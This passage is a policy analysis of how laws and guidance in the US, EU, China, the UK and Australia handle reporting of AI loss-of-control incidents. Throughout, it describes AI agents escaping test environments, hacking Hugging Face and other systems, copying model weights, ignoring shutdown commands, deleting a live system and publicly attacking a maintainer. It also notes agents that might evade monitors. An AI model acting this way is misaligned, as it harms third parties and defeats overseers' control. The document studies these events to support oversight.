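Newsom's office replied to critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but this is only partly true of the reporting trigger. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend yearly updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident, which triggers reporting. The legislature can still amend that definition itself.

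New York's new office, which Matias and Zhang call DIGIT, has more freedom because the RAISE Act lets it adopt regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. It might be able to use this power to ask for reports of lesser events without another amendment.

### Federal policy

No federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its agents have broken out of a test. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes more general laws that sometimes apply. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data, and some federal laws do the same for industries such as healthcare. The Federal Trade Commission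 can also pursue a company that conceals known dangers or misrepresents its safeguards.

These laws protect investors, consumers and people whose data has leaked, so many losses of control fall outside them. Fischer and Presta note that most reported attacks by AI agents did not expose personal data. An intrusion that costs a very large company a few million dollars may not matter to its investors, even if the way the agent escaped should worry everyone else. The 20 visa applications that Anthropic's model filed would probably not have triggered any of these reporting duties.

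The federal government has relied on voluntary measures instead. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Fischer and Presta, the accord commits them to four layers of controls and to audits.

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA deals directly with incidents. It contains ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026). Hoefer explains that the guidance creates channels for reporting both control incidents and near-misses to the three agencies.

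The federal guidance is voluntary and has a lower threshold for reporting than California's mandatory requirement. A developer that followed the guidance would therefore share events with the federal government that it had no duty to report to California. The visa applications are an example, since they look like a control incident but hurt nobody.

Each of the state laws provides for state officials to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards at least equivalent to the state's own. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standards instead, and would violate state law if it failed to meet them. A voluntary federal document could therefore become binding on a company that had opted in. Illinois also requires the federal document to provide for independent audits.

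The White House's Super Intelligence Force went further in October when it announced that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents, but no statute clearly requires them to obey. The Force also did not specify whether "immediately" runs from the event, its detection or the end of an investigation. It asked Emil Michael, Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process that would cover breaches, hacks and other incidents, a wider range than the guidance covers. There was no public sign of a finished process by 30 November, when Fischer and Presta wrote that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

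Congress is considering proposals but has not passed a law. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill that would require companies to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm. A Senate proposal would create a duty of care and let the Secretary of Commerce seek evidence that companies are taking precautions. A federal law could also weaken reporting, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The Trump administration wants a single federal law to replace differing state laws.

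### How low the trigger should be

One reason to set a high trigger is that a lower one might produce too many reports. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) reports that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer of 2026. If 1,000 occurred in three months, a state office would receive about 11 reports a day. A small team could read that many short forms, but it couldn't investigate them all and might miss the serious ones.

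Companies may also be less frank if more events carry legal consequences. Hoefer points out that a useful report describes which safeguards failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. A company might therefore investigate less or write less down. Matias and Zhang warn that the RAISE Act already gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting. The state laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, but this does not protect a company from the officials who receive them. In Illinois, for example, the Attorney General both receives the reports and brings the cases for fines.

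These are good reasons to limit the burden of each report and how officials can use it, but weaker reasons to wait for deaths before requiring one. Officials will normally hear about an accident that kills 51 people even without a required report, so a report at that point adds little. Arnold and Llerena would instead ask for reports of events that are most likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks, including unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and failures of safety or security. Under their proposal, loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but other events could require one too.

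In July 2026, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and warned that other developers might have had failures they had not disclosed. Meta and Google later acknowledged incidents of their own.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends mandatory reports of near-misses, including those during training, evaluation and internal use, but independent investigations only for sufficiently serious events. It also proposes rules requiring developers to preserve certain data. To encourage early and candid reports, it suggests trying "safe harbor" arrangements, which generally give a company some legal protection if it meets set conditions.

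Arnold and Llerena would accept a bare notice while repairs are under way. They would also let companies report many events periodically, and combine and anonymise the details. A few of the most severe incidents would still need an immediate response from law enforcement.

Under such a tiered system, the payroll agent's draft plan to use an open gateway might take up one line in a quarterly report. The break-in at Hugging Face would require a short notice within days, a full account later and an independent investigation. If an agent was about to cut off a hospital's oxygen, the developer would have to call the authorities at once, without first deciding whether the agent had deceived anyone.

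## Reporting triggers in the European Union, China and the United Kingdom

The European Union already has something close to such tiers. A developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice has 2 to 15 days to file a first report, depending on the harm. But the code is voluntary, and many losses of control would not meet the definition of a "serious incident" in the law behind it.

### The Act, the code and the guidance

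Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of four kinds of harm:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

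This definition is wider than the trigger in the American state laws. Property damage well below $1 billion can count, and nobody has to show that an agent deceived its developer. But it still requires that harm has already happened.

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, these providers must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for such models.

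The Act does not say how many days "undue delay" means for these models. The Code of Practice does, and act legal lists its deadlines for the first report:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying out of model weights | 5 days |
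| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company has longer to report a death than a power cut, which looks odd. The 2-, 10- and 15-day deadlines match those in Article 73 of the Act, a separate reporting rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The code itself added the 5-day deadline and the category it covers, cybersecurity breaches, which are not among the four harms in Article 3(49).

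That category also contains the EU rules' closest equivalent to a loss-of-control trigger. The code refers to "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights, so it covers a model copying out its own weights as well as someone stealing them.

The periods start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, so the company can't delay its report because its investigation is unfinished. The Commission's reporting template also allows for incomplete information. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response and any recommendations to the authorities, and the company notes anything it does not yet know. The root cause can wait for a later report. Updates follow every four weeks, and the final report is due within 60 days of the incident being resolved.

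This deals with part of Arnold and Llerena's complaint about the American laws, because a company can report before it understands why its agents did something. The company still has to decide whether the event is a serious incident, and Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* points out that the code leaves the criteria for reporting open. Act legal's smaller complaint is that the template has no field to show whether a report is the first, an update or the last.

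The code also requires companies to look for incidents, which the American state laws do not. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), they must monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and third parties a clear way to report incidents.

Article 55 legally binds every provider of a model with systemic risk on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The code binds only its signatories, which include OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, so it must report "without undue delay" under the Act but has not accepted the code's 5-day deadline. Companies that have not signed may demonstrate compliance in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

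The Commission has also issued guidelines that count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta note that these are not binding. They show how the Commission is likely to read the Act, though a court could read it differently.

Article 73 will affect many more companies, because it covers businesses that sell high-risk systems built on another company's model. It has little effect for now. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) that the EU has postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems but left the rules for general-purpose models in force.

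### A risk to assess, not an event to report

The code requires signatories to assess the risk of loss of control. The Commission told Tech Policy Press that the Act itself requires providers of advanced models to assess and mitigate this risk, and that the duty applies to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). But the Act treats a loss of control as a serious incident only if it leads to one of the four harms.

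If a model copies itself onto a foreign cloud provider's servers without hurting anyone or breaking anything, its developer probably has nothing to report under Article 3(49) alone. But if the developer has signed the voluntary code, it should report the copy within five days, because the model itself made it.

Even the code's list does not cover an agent that stays on its operator's own servers. Suppose such an agent ignores every shutdown command for a week, until engineers stop it by disconnecting the machines. For that week the company had lost the ability to shut the agent down, which is loss of control under the code's definition. But there was no breach, exfiltration or outside harm. The company would have to assess the risk of this happening again, but it would not clearly have to report the incident to anyone.

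The code still counts such events as near-misses. According to Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a near-miss can oblige a signatory to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model. A report on a serious incident should also include any patterns in near-misses that may be connected to the incident. The AI Office can therefore usually learn about a near-miss only through these documents, and an official who wanted early warning would have to find the relevant paragraph in a long model report.

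### The Hugging Face incident under the EU rule

The break-in at Hugging Face does not fit the four harms well. Nobody died or was injured. Even if Hugging Face's platform counted as critical infrastructure, the break-in did not irreversibly disrupt its operations. The agents copied four private code repositories, but Hugging Face still had the originals, so "serious harm to property" is hard to argue unless the clean-up was very costly. An infringement of fundamental rights is more plausible, because the agents read some internal data. If that included personal data, lawyers could argue that the agents infringed EU data protection rules.

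Fischer and Presta conclude that the definition arguably wouldn't cover the attack. Lawyers can argue the opposite from the Commission's guidelines and the code, which lists cyberattacks by name. OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in on 20 July 2026, so if the definition does cover the attack, the company's first report was due by 25 July.

The dispute is about whether the guidelines and the code can add a fifth kind of harm to the Act's four. On a strict reading, they can't. The code only describes how to comply with Article 55, which uses the Act's own definition, so a breach that causes none of the four harms doesn't have to be reported, even if the code clearly sets a deadline for reporting it. The broader reading has the better practical case, because Article 55 also requires providers to assess systemic risks and secure their models, and the AI Office can hardly supervise either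 duty if nobody tells it when a model hacks another company. But the strict reading is closer to the Act's wording, and OpenAI or any other company facing a fine would argue for it.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argue that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The claim about future incidents seems right even on the broad reading. The agents at Hugging Face attacked somebody's computers, so the event could fall under a cybersecurity category. Anthropic's model filed its visa applications through a public web form. If a model did the same to a European consulate, there would be no cyberattack to report and probably none of the four harms, even though it would still be a failure of control.

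OpenAI formally reported the Hugging Face incident, which involved its agents, to the EU's AI Office. Officials in California, where OpenAI is based, said the same event fell below their threshold. The EU report doesn't settle the legal question, because under the template a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a cautious company may report something it does not think it has to.

### What OpenAI did not report

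In May 2026, OpenAI's agents used RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers made this public in September and alleged that the agents had also tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026), RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts for four days from 12 May and removed more than 500 malicious files.

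A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems. *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Euractiv article, adds that the company also did not report a case in which its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised discussion forum. Hennis, however, had written ten days earlier that OpenAI did file a report on that website. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

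It is hard to say whether that reading is wrong. Soares says the Act required a report on the RubyGems incident, while Euractiv considers it unclear how severe an incident must be to require one. A four-day freeze on new accounts is a nuisance but probably not serious harm to property. If the agents did try to exploit a flaw, the event looks more like a less successful version of the cyberattack that OpenAI reported in July. The case for reporting then depends on what the agents were attempting. OpenAI was best placed to find that out but had little legal incentive to investigate.

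In mid-September OpenAI disclosed further cases of misalignment and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. The framework may improve its reporting, but the company still chooses which events to report.

### Enforcement so far

The reporting duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI announced its role in the break-in. The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

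Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers. The first is to demand documents and information, and a company that refuses or gives incomplete or misleading answers can be fined for that alone. The second is to obtain access to a model to evaluate it. The third is to order corrective measures, up to removing the model from the EU market. The first power may be the most useful against a company that reported too little, because the office can ask about an event without first proving it was a serious incident.

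The office used this power in October. It sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had handed over voluntarily insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. The first requests to leading developers also asked about security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes questions about how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response.

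The first of these questions shows that, four months after the break-in at Hugging Face, the regulator with the strongest reporting rule was still asking two companies how many incidents they had had.

On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. They could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Some earlier accounts, including Fischer and Presta's, had described the October requests as an investigation, but a request for information does not accuse a company of anything.

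The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents escaped during tests, so some lawyers think the Act does not apply to the incidents. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is essentially product legislation, built around placing things on the market, and that applying it to unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions".

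The Commission replies that the duties for these models cover the whole lifecycle, starting with pre-training. It can also point out that the exemption fits the facts poorly. Two OpenAI models took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, and Arnold and Llerena describe only one of them as unreleased. If the other was already on the EU market, OpenAI would find it hard to claim the exemption for that model. The exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, but this gives the Commission limited help because OpenAI had planned a closed test and its agents reached the real world by breaking out of it.

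If the lawyers who rely on the exemption are right, developers would have to tell the EU the least about models still in testing, which often run with fewer safeguards than the released versions. That would be a strange result for a law about systemic risk, but it could still be the correct reading of the text, in which case legislators would have to amend the law.

People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission treats them that way, it could fine a company without deciding whether the break-in was a serious incident, and the reporting trigger would remain unclear.

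Even if the EU enforces its reporting rule well, the AI Office will mostly learn what the company chooses to find out, because the regime does not require an independent investigation after an incident, as GovAI notes. The Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to make such an agreement, since the AI Office may soon know things about American developers that American officials do not.

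### China

China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. China's 2023 measures on generative AI services require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Loss of control does not itself trigger China's reporting duties, so an agent that copies itself to another server would not have to be reported under these measures.

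Loss of control appears instead in the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies first published in 2024. The first version warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources, replicate itself and try to seize control from people. Version 2.0, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. It also proposed grading AI risks by where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is deployed. These factors describe a system before anything goes wrong, so the grading resembles a capability threshold more than a severity scale for incidents. The framework is non-binding guidance.

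China's rules on reporting cyber incidents are binding and far more exact. They took effect on 1 November 2025 and sort incidents into four levels: general, relatively major, major and particularly major. An incident can count as relatively major if it exposes the personal information of more than a million people or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000). For particularly major incidents, the thresholds are 100 million people and 100 million yuan.

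From the second level upwards, operators have only hours to report:

| Who runs the affected network | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Operators of critical information infrastructure | 1 hour |
| Central government bodies | 2 hours |
| Other network operators | 4 hours |

An operator that cannot yet judge the cause can send the basic facts first and add the rest later. When infrastructure or ordinary operators report the most serious incidents, the authority that receives the report must pass it up to national level within an hour. The EU code's deadline for a cyberattack is much longer, at five days.

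These rules can cover events caused by AI because they define an incident by the harm to networks, systems or data, whatever the cause. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese company's systems and caused 6 million yuan of direct losses, the company would have to report the incident within four hours, as it would after an attack by a criminal. It would not need to know that an AI was responsible. This makes the rule easy to apply, but the authorities might not learn of the AI's role.

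The rules are much less useful for catching a loss of control early. They bind the operator of the hacked network, and only once the damage is large. The developer whose agent hacked it might not have to report anything unless its own network had also been damaged. If a developer could no longer stop its agent, but the agent had damaged nothing, the incident would fall below the lowest reportable level.

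### The United Kingdom and Australia

By the end of 2025, the British Parliament had passed no law requiring AI developers to report a loss of control. Under other rules, an organisation generally has 72 hours to tell the data protection regulator about a breach of personal data that puts people at risk, and operators of essential services have the same period to report serious disruptions. A government bill introduced in November 2025 proposed a first notice within 24 hours for significant cyber incidents and extended the rules to data centres. All of these triggers concern effects on data or services, so a developer would have to report a loss of control only if it happened to cause one of those effects.

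The UK AI Security Institute is a research body inside a government department and has no power to fine a developer or demand a report. It tests models, often before their release, with the agreement of the companies that make them. Testing can give officials knowledge of a model's capabilities before any incident, which a reporting rule does not. But it depends on companies' continued cooperation, and agreeing to a test does not commit a company to tell the institute when an agent escapes.

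The institute's account of what its own agents did in July 2026 is an example of a useful report, with far more detail than California's law requires.

Australia's breach of the Medicare statistics portal shows why it matters which organisation has to report. Australian law, like the British and Chinese rules, puts most of the duty to report on the victim. An organisation must give notice if personal information it holds is exposed in a way that is likely to cause serious harm, and operators of critical infrastructure have as little as 12 hours to report a serious cyberattack. Neither rule helps much if the victim has not noticed the intrusion. In this case OpenAI knew about the breach for 30 days before it told the government. Only a duty on the developer, not the portal's operator, could have shortened that delay, and Article 55 would impose one only if the breach counted as a serious incident.

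## Who declares an incident, and on what evidence

A duty on the developer helps only if somebody there notices the incident and is willing to declare it. Often no single organisation has all the evidence. When the payroll agent copied 4,000 salary records to an outside server overnight, the payroll company's gateway logged the transfer. If the company rents the agent from a frontier developer, the developer may hold the transcript of the agent's reasoning and commands. The owner of the outside server has only unexplained files.

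### From the first alert to the government

The quickest signal is an alert from the payroll company's monitoring software. But monitors can fail, and a capable agent might learn to avoid or disable them, so NIST, NSA and CISA list validating and securing the monitors as a separate practice. The first signal may instead be a complaint from the server's owner, who can't tell whether a thief, a careless employee or an AI agent sent the files. The agencies advise companies to set up a channel for such complaints, which may otherwise sit in a sales inbox for a week.

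The duty engineer then has to decide whether the signal indicates an incident. Japan AISI proposes observability and controllability as criteria for AI incidents, which here mean whether the engineers can see what the agent did and whether they can contain it. They can often answer both questions without knowing why the agent acted, and if either answer is no, they have good reason to wake a manager. The US agencies also recommend deciding in advance how to respond to particular scenarios and having software enforce those decisions. Such a rule might have stopped OpenAI's run on 27 June, which the on-call staff allowed to continue.

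The manager who gives the event a provisional grade has incomplete logs and usually no agreed scale, and may also have to answer for disruption such as a missed payroll.

In a 2025 RAND study, Somani and colleagues looked for gaps in the detection, escalation and containment of AI loss of control. They found no clear threshold for an emergency response, and no consensus on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs were best. Detection relied on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with limited checks by independent evaluators. Developers' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation, so two companies could see the same warning signs and only one might call for help.

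They recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They also said developers should write escalation protocols, rehearse them regularly and prepare fast, flexible ways to contain a system. Governments should consider mandatory reporting, and should give developers' employees channels for disclosure and protect whistleblowers.

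Some of this has since happened. Three US states have passed reporting laws, and the October guidance recommends drills. But there is still no common threshold for an emergency response, so safeguards for employees matter more. An engineer who thinks a manager has graded an event too low has seen evidence that no outsider has.

An incident can go unreported because each organisation expects another to report it. The payroll company may assume that the developer will call the authorities, while the developer may not know whose server received the files. More than 400 people from government, industry and academia discussed such problems at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026. The workshop report, published in November as IR 8621, lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work, along with monitoring and evidence collection. The workshop took place two months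 before the break-in at Hugging Face, so participants could not draw on that summer's best-documented cases.

NIST's plans may also leave a gap, because a control incident that harms nobody, such as the 20 visa applications, fits neither of the two projects the agency planned to start with well. *AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST workshop slides, describes one project on attacks against AI systems and another on misuse and malfunction that cause harm, particularly to national security and public safety.

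Investigators need the transcript most of all, and the developer controls it. If the developer deletes transcripts after 30 days and the server's owner complains on day 40, investigators may never learn whether someone had instructed the agent. GovAI therefore wants the rules to specify which data developers must keep.

Someone has to be able to change an incident's first grade. In September 2026, Anthropic withdrew its judgement that its models' intrusions were mainly an operational failure. But it was revising its own decision, and a less candid company could have let the first one stand. GovAI also wants developers to plan how they will fix each failure, and wants someone to check that they do and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

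### Detection from outside

Outsiders could rely less on the developer if they were able to detect a loss of control themselves. Bollinger and colleagues studied whether outsiders can do this with open-source intelligence, the analysis of information anyone can lawfully obtain. They drew on existing research and 14 interviews with specialists in AI, cybersecurity and investigation to identify 12 kinds of observable trace and recommend three detection methods as priorities.

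- **Collecting transcripts:** analysts search conversations that users have shared publicly for signs of deception or scheming. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has documented hundreds of incidents this way.
- **Tracking infrastructure:** analysts use internet address records, security certificates and hosting data to look for AI systems that make unexpected connections or copy themselves.
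- **Comparing words with actions:** analysts check what a system tells its operators against what it actually does.

Bollinger and colleagues consider two kinds of loss of control. An agent may escape and acquire resources, or an agent that an institution deployed legitimately may go beyond its intended limits. They would begin with the second kind because it requires no new abilities. In December 2025, for instance, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was given a routine bug to fix, decided to delete and rebuild the live system, and caused a 13-hour outage.

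They are more optimistic about tracking infrastructure than their own ratings justify. They argue that outsiders can use all three methods without help from AI companies or national security agencies, yet they rate the feasibility of spotting unexpected connections or copies as low unless a regulator provides access. The specialists they interviewed had the most confidence in watching traffic to the few cloud companies that run frontier models, but described this as closer to signals intelligence, which most volunteers and charities can't do.

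The study also acknowledges that open sources alone aren't enough to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Much of the best evidence is in private logs, and an agent running entirely on its owner's machines leaves few traces outside them. Collecting transcripts that users share also misses cases like the Hugging Face break-in, where the agents were working in an internal test and had no users to share their conversations.

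When Bollinger and colleagues published in June 2026, they knew of no confirmed loss of control, so they could not validate their methods. Outsiders can notice an incident before the developer understands it. In the following months, Hugging Face announced its break-in four days before OpenAI connected its own agents with it. But Hugging Face found out by being attacked, and an outsider often can't tell whose agent is responsible.

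GovAI recommends more reliable ways to trace actions to particular agents. If each agent's traffic carried a label that others could verify, the owner of a breached server would know which company to contact. An escaped agent might remove its label, though, so this would probably work best for agents that cause breaches by mistake.

### Who bears the cost of declaring

The developer is usually the first to know about an incident and the first to suffer from declaring it, through stopped work, lawyers' fees and bad publicity. But much of the harm from staying silent falls on other people.

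Suppose the harm from a missed event (M) is 99 times the harm from a false alarm (F). Society then benefits, on average, from declaring any event with more than a 1% chance of being real. For a company that bears all of F but only a tenth of M, that threshold rises to F / (F + 0.1M), or about 9%. If the company considers only its own interests, it will stay silent about an event with a 5% chance of being real, although everyone else would want to know.

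A regulator may have the opposite bias. Officials take much of the blame for a missed disaster but don't lose money when a company stops work unnecessarily. A regulator that felt all of M and only a tenth of F would declare an incident at about 0.1%. All these shares are invented, but they show why a company and a regulator could honestly disagree about the same evidence.

Companies don't always behave as badly as the calculation suggests. Staff may push for openness, and a company that expects to be found out has a reason to disclose an incident first. Anthropic searched its old transcripts for intrusions, although the American state laws did not require it to. Google, by contrast, disclosed its case only after a newspaper asked about it.

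Governments can correct the bias by fining companies that hide incidents, but a fine deters only if someone is likely to discover what was hidden. If the penalty is $1 million and the chance of being caught is 10%, the expected fine is $100,000, which is tiny for a frontier developer. Better outside detection would therefore strengthen the reporting laws even if it never provided the first warning of an incident.

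GovAI's proposed trial of safe harbor arrangements is an attempt to make declaring an incident less risky for companies. Deciding how much protection to give is difficult. If an early report shielded a company from every penalty, the company could neglect its barriers and escape punishment by reporting each breach promptly. Protecting it from penalties based solely on the report, while leaving it liable for the damage, would avoid most of that problem.

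Companies can also disclose problems privately to one another. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The threats covered are unauthorised access to frontier models and manipulation of them, which don't clearly include an agent that breaks out by itself. It is also unclear how the companies use the agreement. Disclosing a breach to a rival is less embarrassing than disclosing it publicly, but it doesn't help the owner of the breached server.

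### Company, regulator or independent body

A company should be able to declare its own incidents because nobody else can do so in the first hour. Its engineers can read the logs, stop the run and phone the victim while a regulator is still finding out which model was involved. If the law let only officials declare an incident, engineers might wait for permission when delay is most dangerous.

A regulator can compare reports from several companies. If three developers each record a minor escape through the same piece of software, each may miss the pattern, but an agency that receives all three reports can warn a fourth developer. A regulator can also have the legal authority to give orders to organisations that did nothing wrong, such as a cloud provider hosting a stray copy of the AI. No AI company should be able to cut off a network or power supply by declaring an emergency itself.

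Officials can use these powers only if they receive the evidence, and people may be less willing to give it to a regulator that also issues fines. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* therefore treats who receives reports, whether reporters stay anonymous and what happens after a report as separate choices, and it compares regulatory agencies with non-regulatory ones. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration can suspend pilots' licences, but pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which has no such power.

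An independent body has less reason than either of them to protect an earlier decision. GovAI bases its case for independent investigations on those that developers allowed in 2026, which produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. Investigators with legal powers could have pursued the questions that the agreement with OpenAI excluded.

CSET proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting with an independent agency that investigates significant incidents. Like GovAI's proposal, this needs a severity threshold for which events qualify. If that depended on the developer's own grade, a company could avoid an investigation by grading an event low, so the investigators should be able to open a case themselves.

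Independent investigators are a poor choice for the first declaration because they need time to gain access and read the transcripts, and few people have the skills to do this work. It would work better for the company to declare provisionally, with the regulator able to raise the grade or declare an incident that the company has missed. The investigators can correct either decision later. The company should not be able to close a serious case alone.

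### When to involve other countries

A national regulator that receives a declaration may have to decide whether to tell other governments. Gomez, Ball and colleagues proposed a flowchart for this decision in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (April 2026). They collected 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and other industries, and kept those that were relevant to the decision, had some precedent and were practical to apply with the information realistically available.

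Intent was dropped as a criterion because assessors can rarely establish it in the early hours of an incident. Assessors therefore don't have to decide whether an AI was misaligned before warning another country. International health rules similarly apply to an outbreak whether or not somebody caused it deliberately.

Assessors work through the steps in order, and each incident ends in one of three outcomes. "Escalate" starts an international response, "alert" provides information or support, and "discard" means no international action is needed.

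| Step | What assessors decide | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was an AI system a cause? | Continue. They discard the case only if they are fairly confident that it was not |
| 2 | Is this kind of use in scope? | Continue. The proposal excludes no uses |
| 3 | Has an AI given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Have a dangerous model's weights leaked without confirmed containment? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to intervene, correct or shut down the system? | Escalate at once if any answer is yes |
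| 4 | Does the event share a root cause with another recent one? | Grade the events together |
| 5 | Has any one type of harm reached level 4 or 5? | Escalate |
| 6 | Has harm occurred in two or more countries, or is it spreading across borders? | Escalate if harm has occurred in several countries, or if the spread is irreversible or needs action abroad to contain. Otherwise alert |
| 7 | Does permanent harm in one country have consequences in another? | Escalate |
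| 8 | Could a near-miss that would have reached level 4 or 5 happen in other developers' systems or other countries? | Alert |

Step 3 lets assessors act before anyone confirms harm. Gomez and colleagues argue that this is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its effects. They cite World Health Organization rules that require countries to report any case of smallpox without first assessing how serious it is.

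The word "confirmed" means the developer has to show that it can shut an agent down. If its engineers think they can but haven't managed to, the condition is met. The stray copy that nobody can delete would therefore go straight to an international response, even though its harm is only Negligible on the scale in step 5.

However, the condition applies to incidents of any size. The developer of a model that anyone can download can never confirm that it is able to shut down every copy, so someone applying the condition literally would escalate even a trivial incident with such a model. The condition would work better if it required that neither the developer nor the operator could stop the system.

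In step 4, assessors look back about 30 days for a shared technical cause, such as the same faulty component. They look back 60 days for a shared way of using AI, and 90 days for similar behaviour in different models, which takes longer to notice. A single company can reliably check only for technical causes, because the other patterns usually appear across several companies. The windows are too short for incidents that developers find late. One of Anthropic's intrusions happened in January 2026 but was discovered only in August, after all three windows had closed.

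In step 5, assessors grade the harm using the five levels of the MIT AI Incident Tracker. Level 1 means little or no discernible impact. Level 2 harm is limited and easy to remedy, and level 3 harm is significant enough to need intervention. Level 4 harm is serious and potentially lasting. Level 5 harm is widespread and potentially irreversible, with deaths or major infrastructure failures. If assessors grouped several events in step 4, they grade the combined harm.

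In step 6, harm may spread through shared software, through people reproducing a dangerous behaviour elsewhere, or through AI systems interacting with one another.

Assessors rate irreversibility with a number, D, from 0 for a full recovery to 1 for a permanent loss. At first, they use the highest value the evidence allows, so uncertainty raises the initial grade. Suppose an agent has damaged the payroll archive and engineers can't rule out that 80% of it is gone for good. The assessors set D to 0.8. If the engineers later find old backups, the assessors may lower D to 0.1.

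The reasoning comes from environmental economics, where Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that it can be worth avoiding an irreversible step while waiting for better information. This is a good argument for preserving evidence and warning other countries early, because both require few resources and are nearly reversible. The argument is weaker for cutting off a region's power, which may itself kill people.

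### Where the test cases exposed gaps

Gomez and colleagues tried the flowchart on ten real incidents, and on variants in which they changed facts such as the number of countries affected. Five of the real incidents reached "escalate", two reached "alert" and three were discarded. The flowchart worked best for distinct, severe events in which the AI's role was clear, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code.

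Only one of the ten cases was mainly about loss of control. In February 2026 a software maintainer rejected a coding agent's contribution, and the agent researched the maintainer and published an attack on them. The case was rated an alert. Yet nobody had identified the agent's operator or underlying model, so it is unclear who could have confirmed that the agent could be shut down. Step 3, if applied literally, might have escalated the case. The test also took place before the break-ins of summer 2026, so it provides little evidence about how the loss-of-control trigger works in practice.

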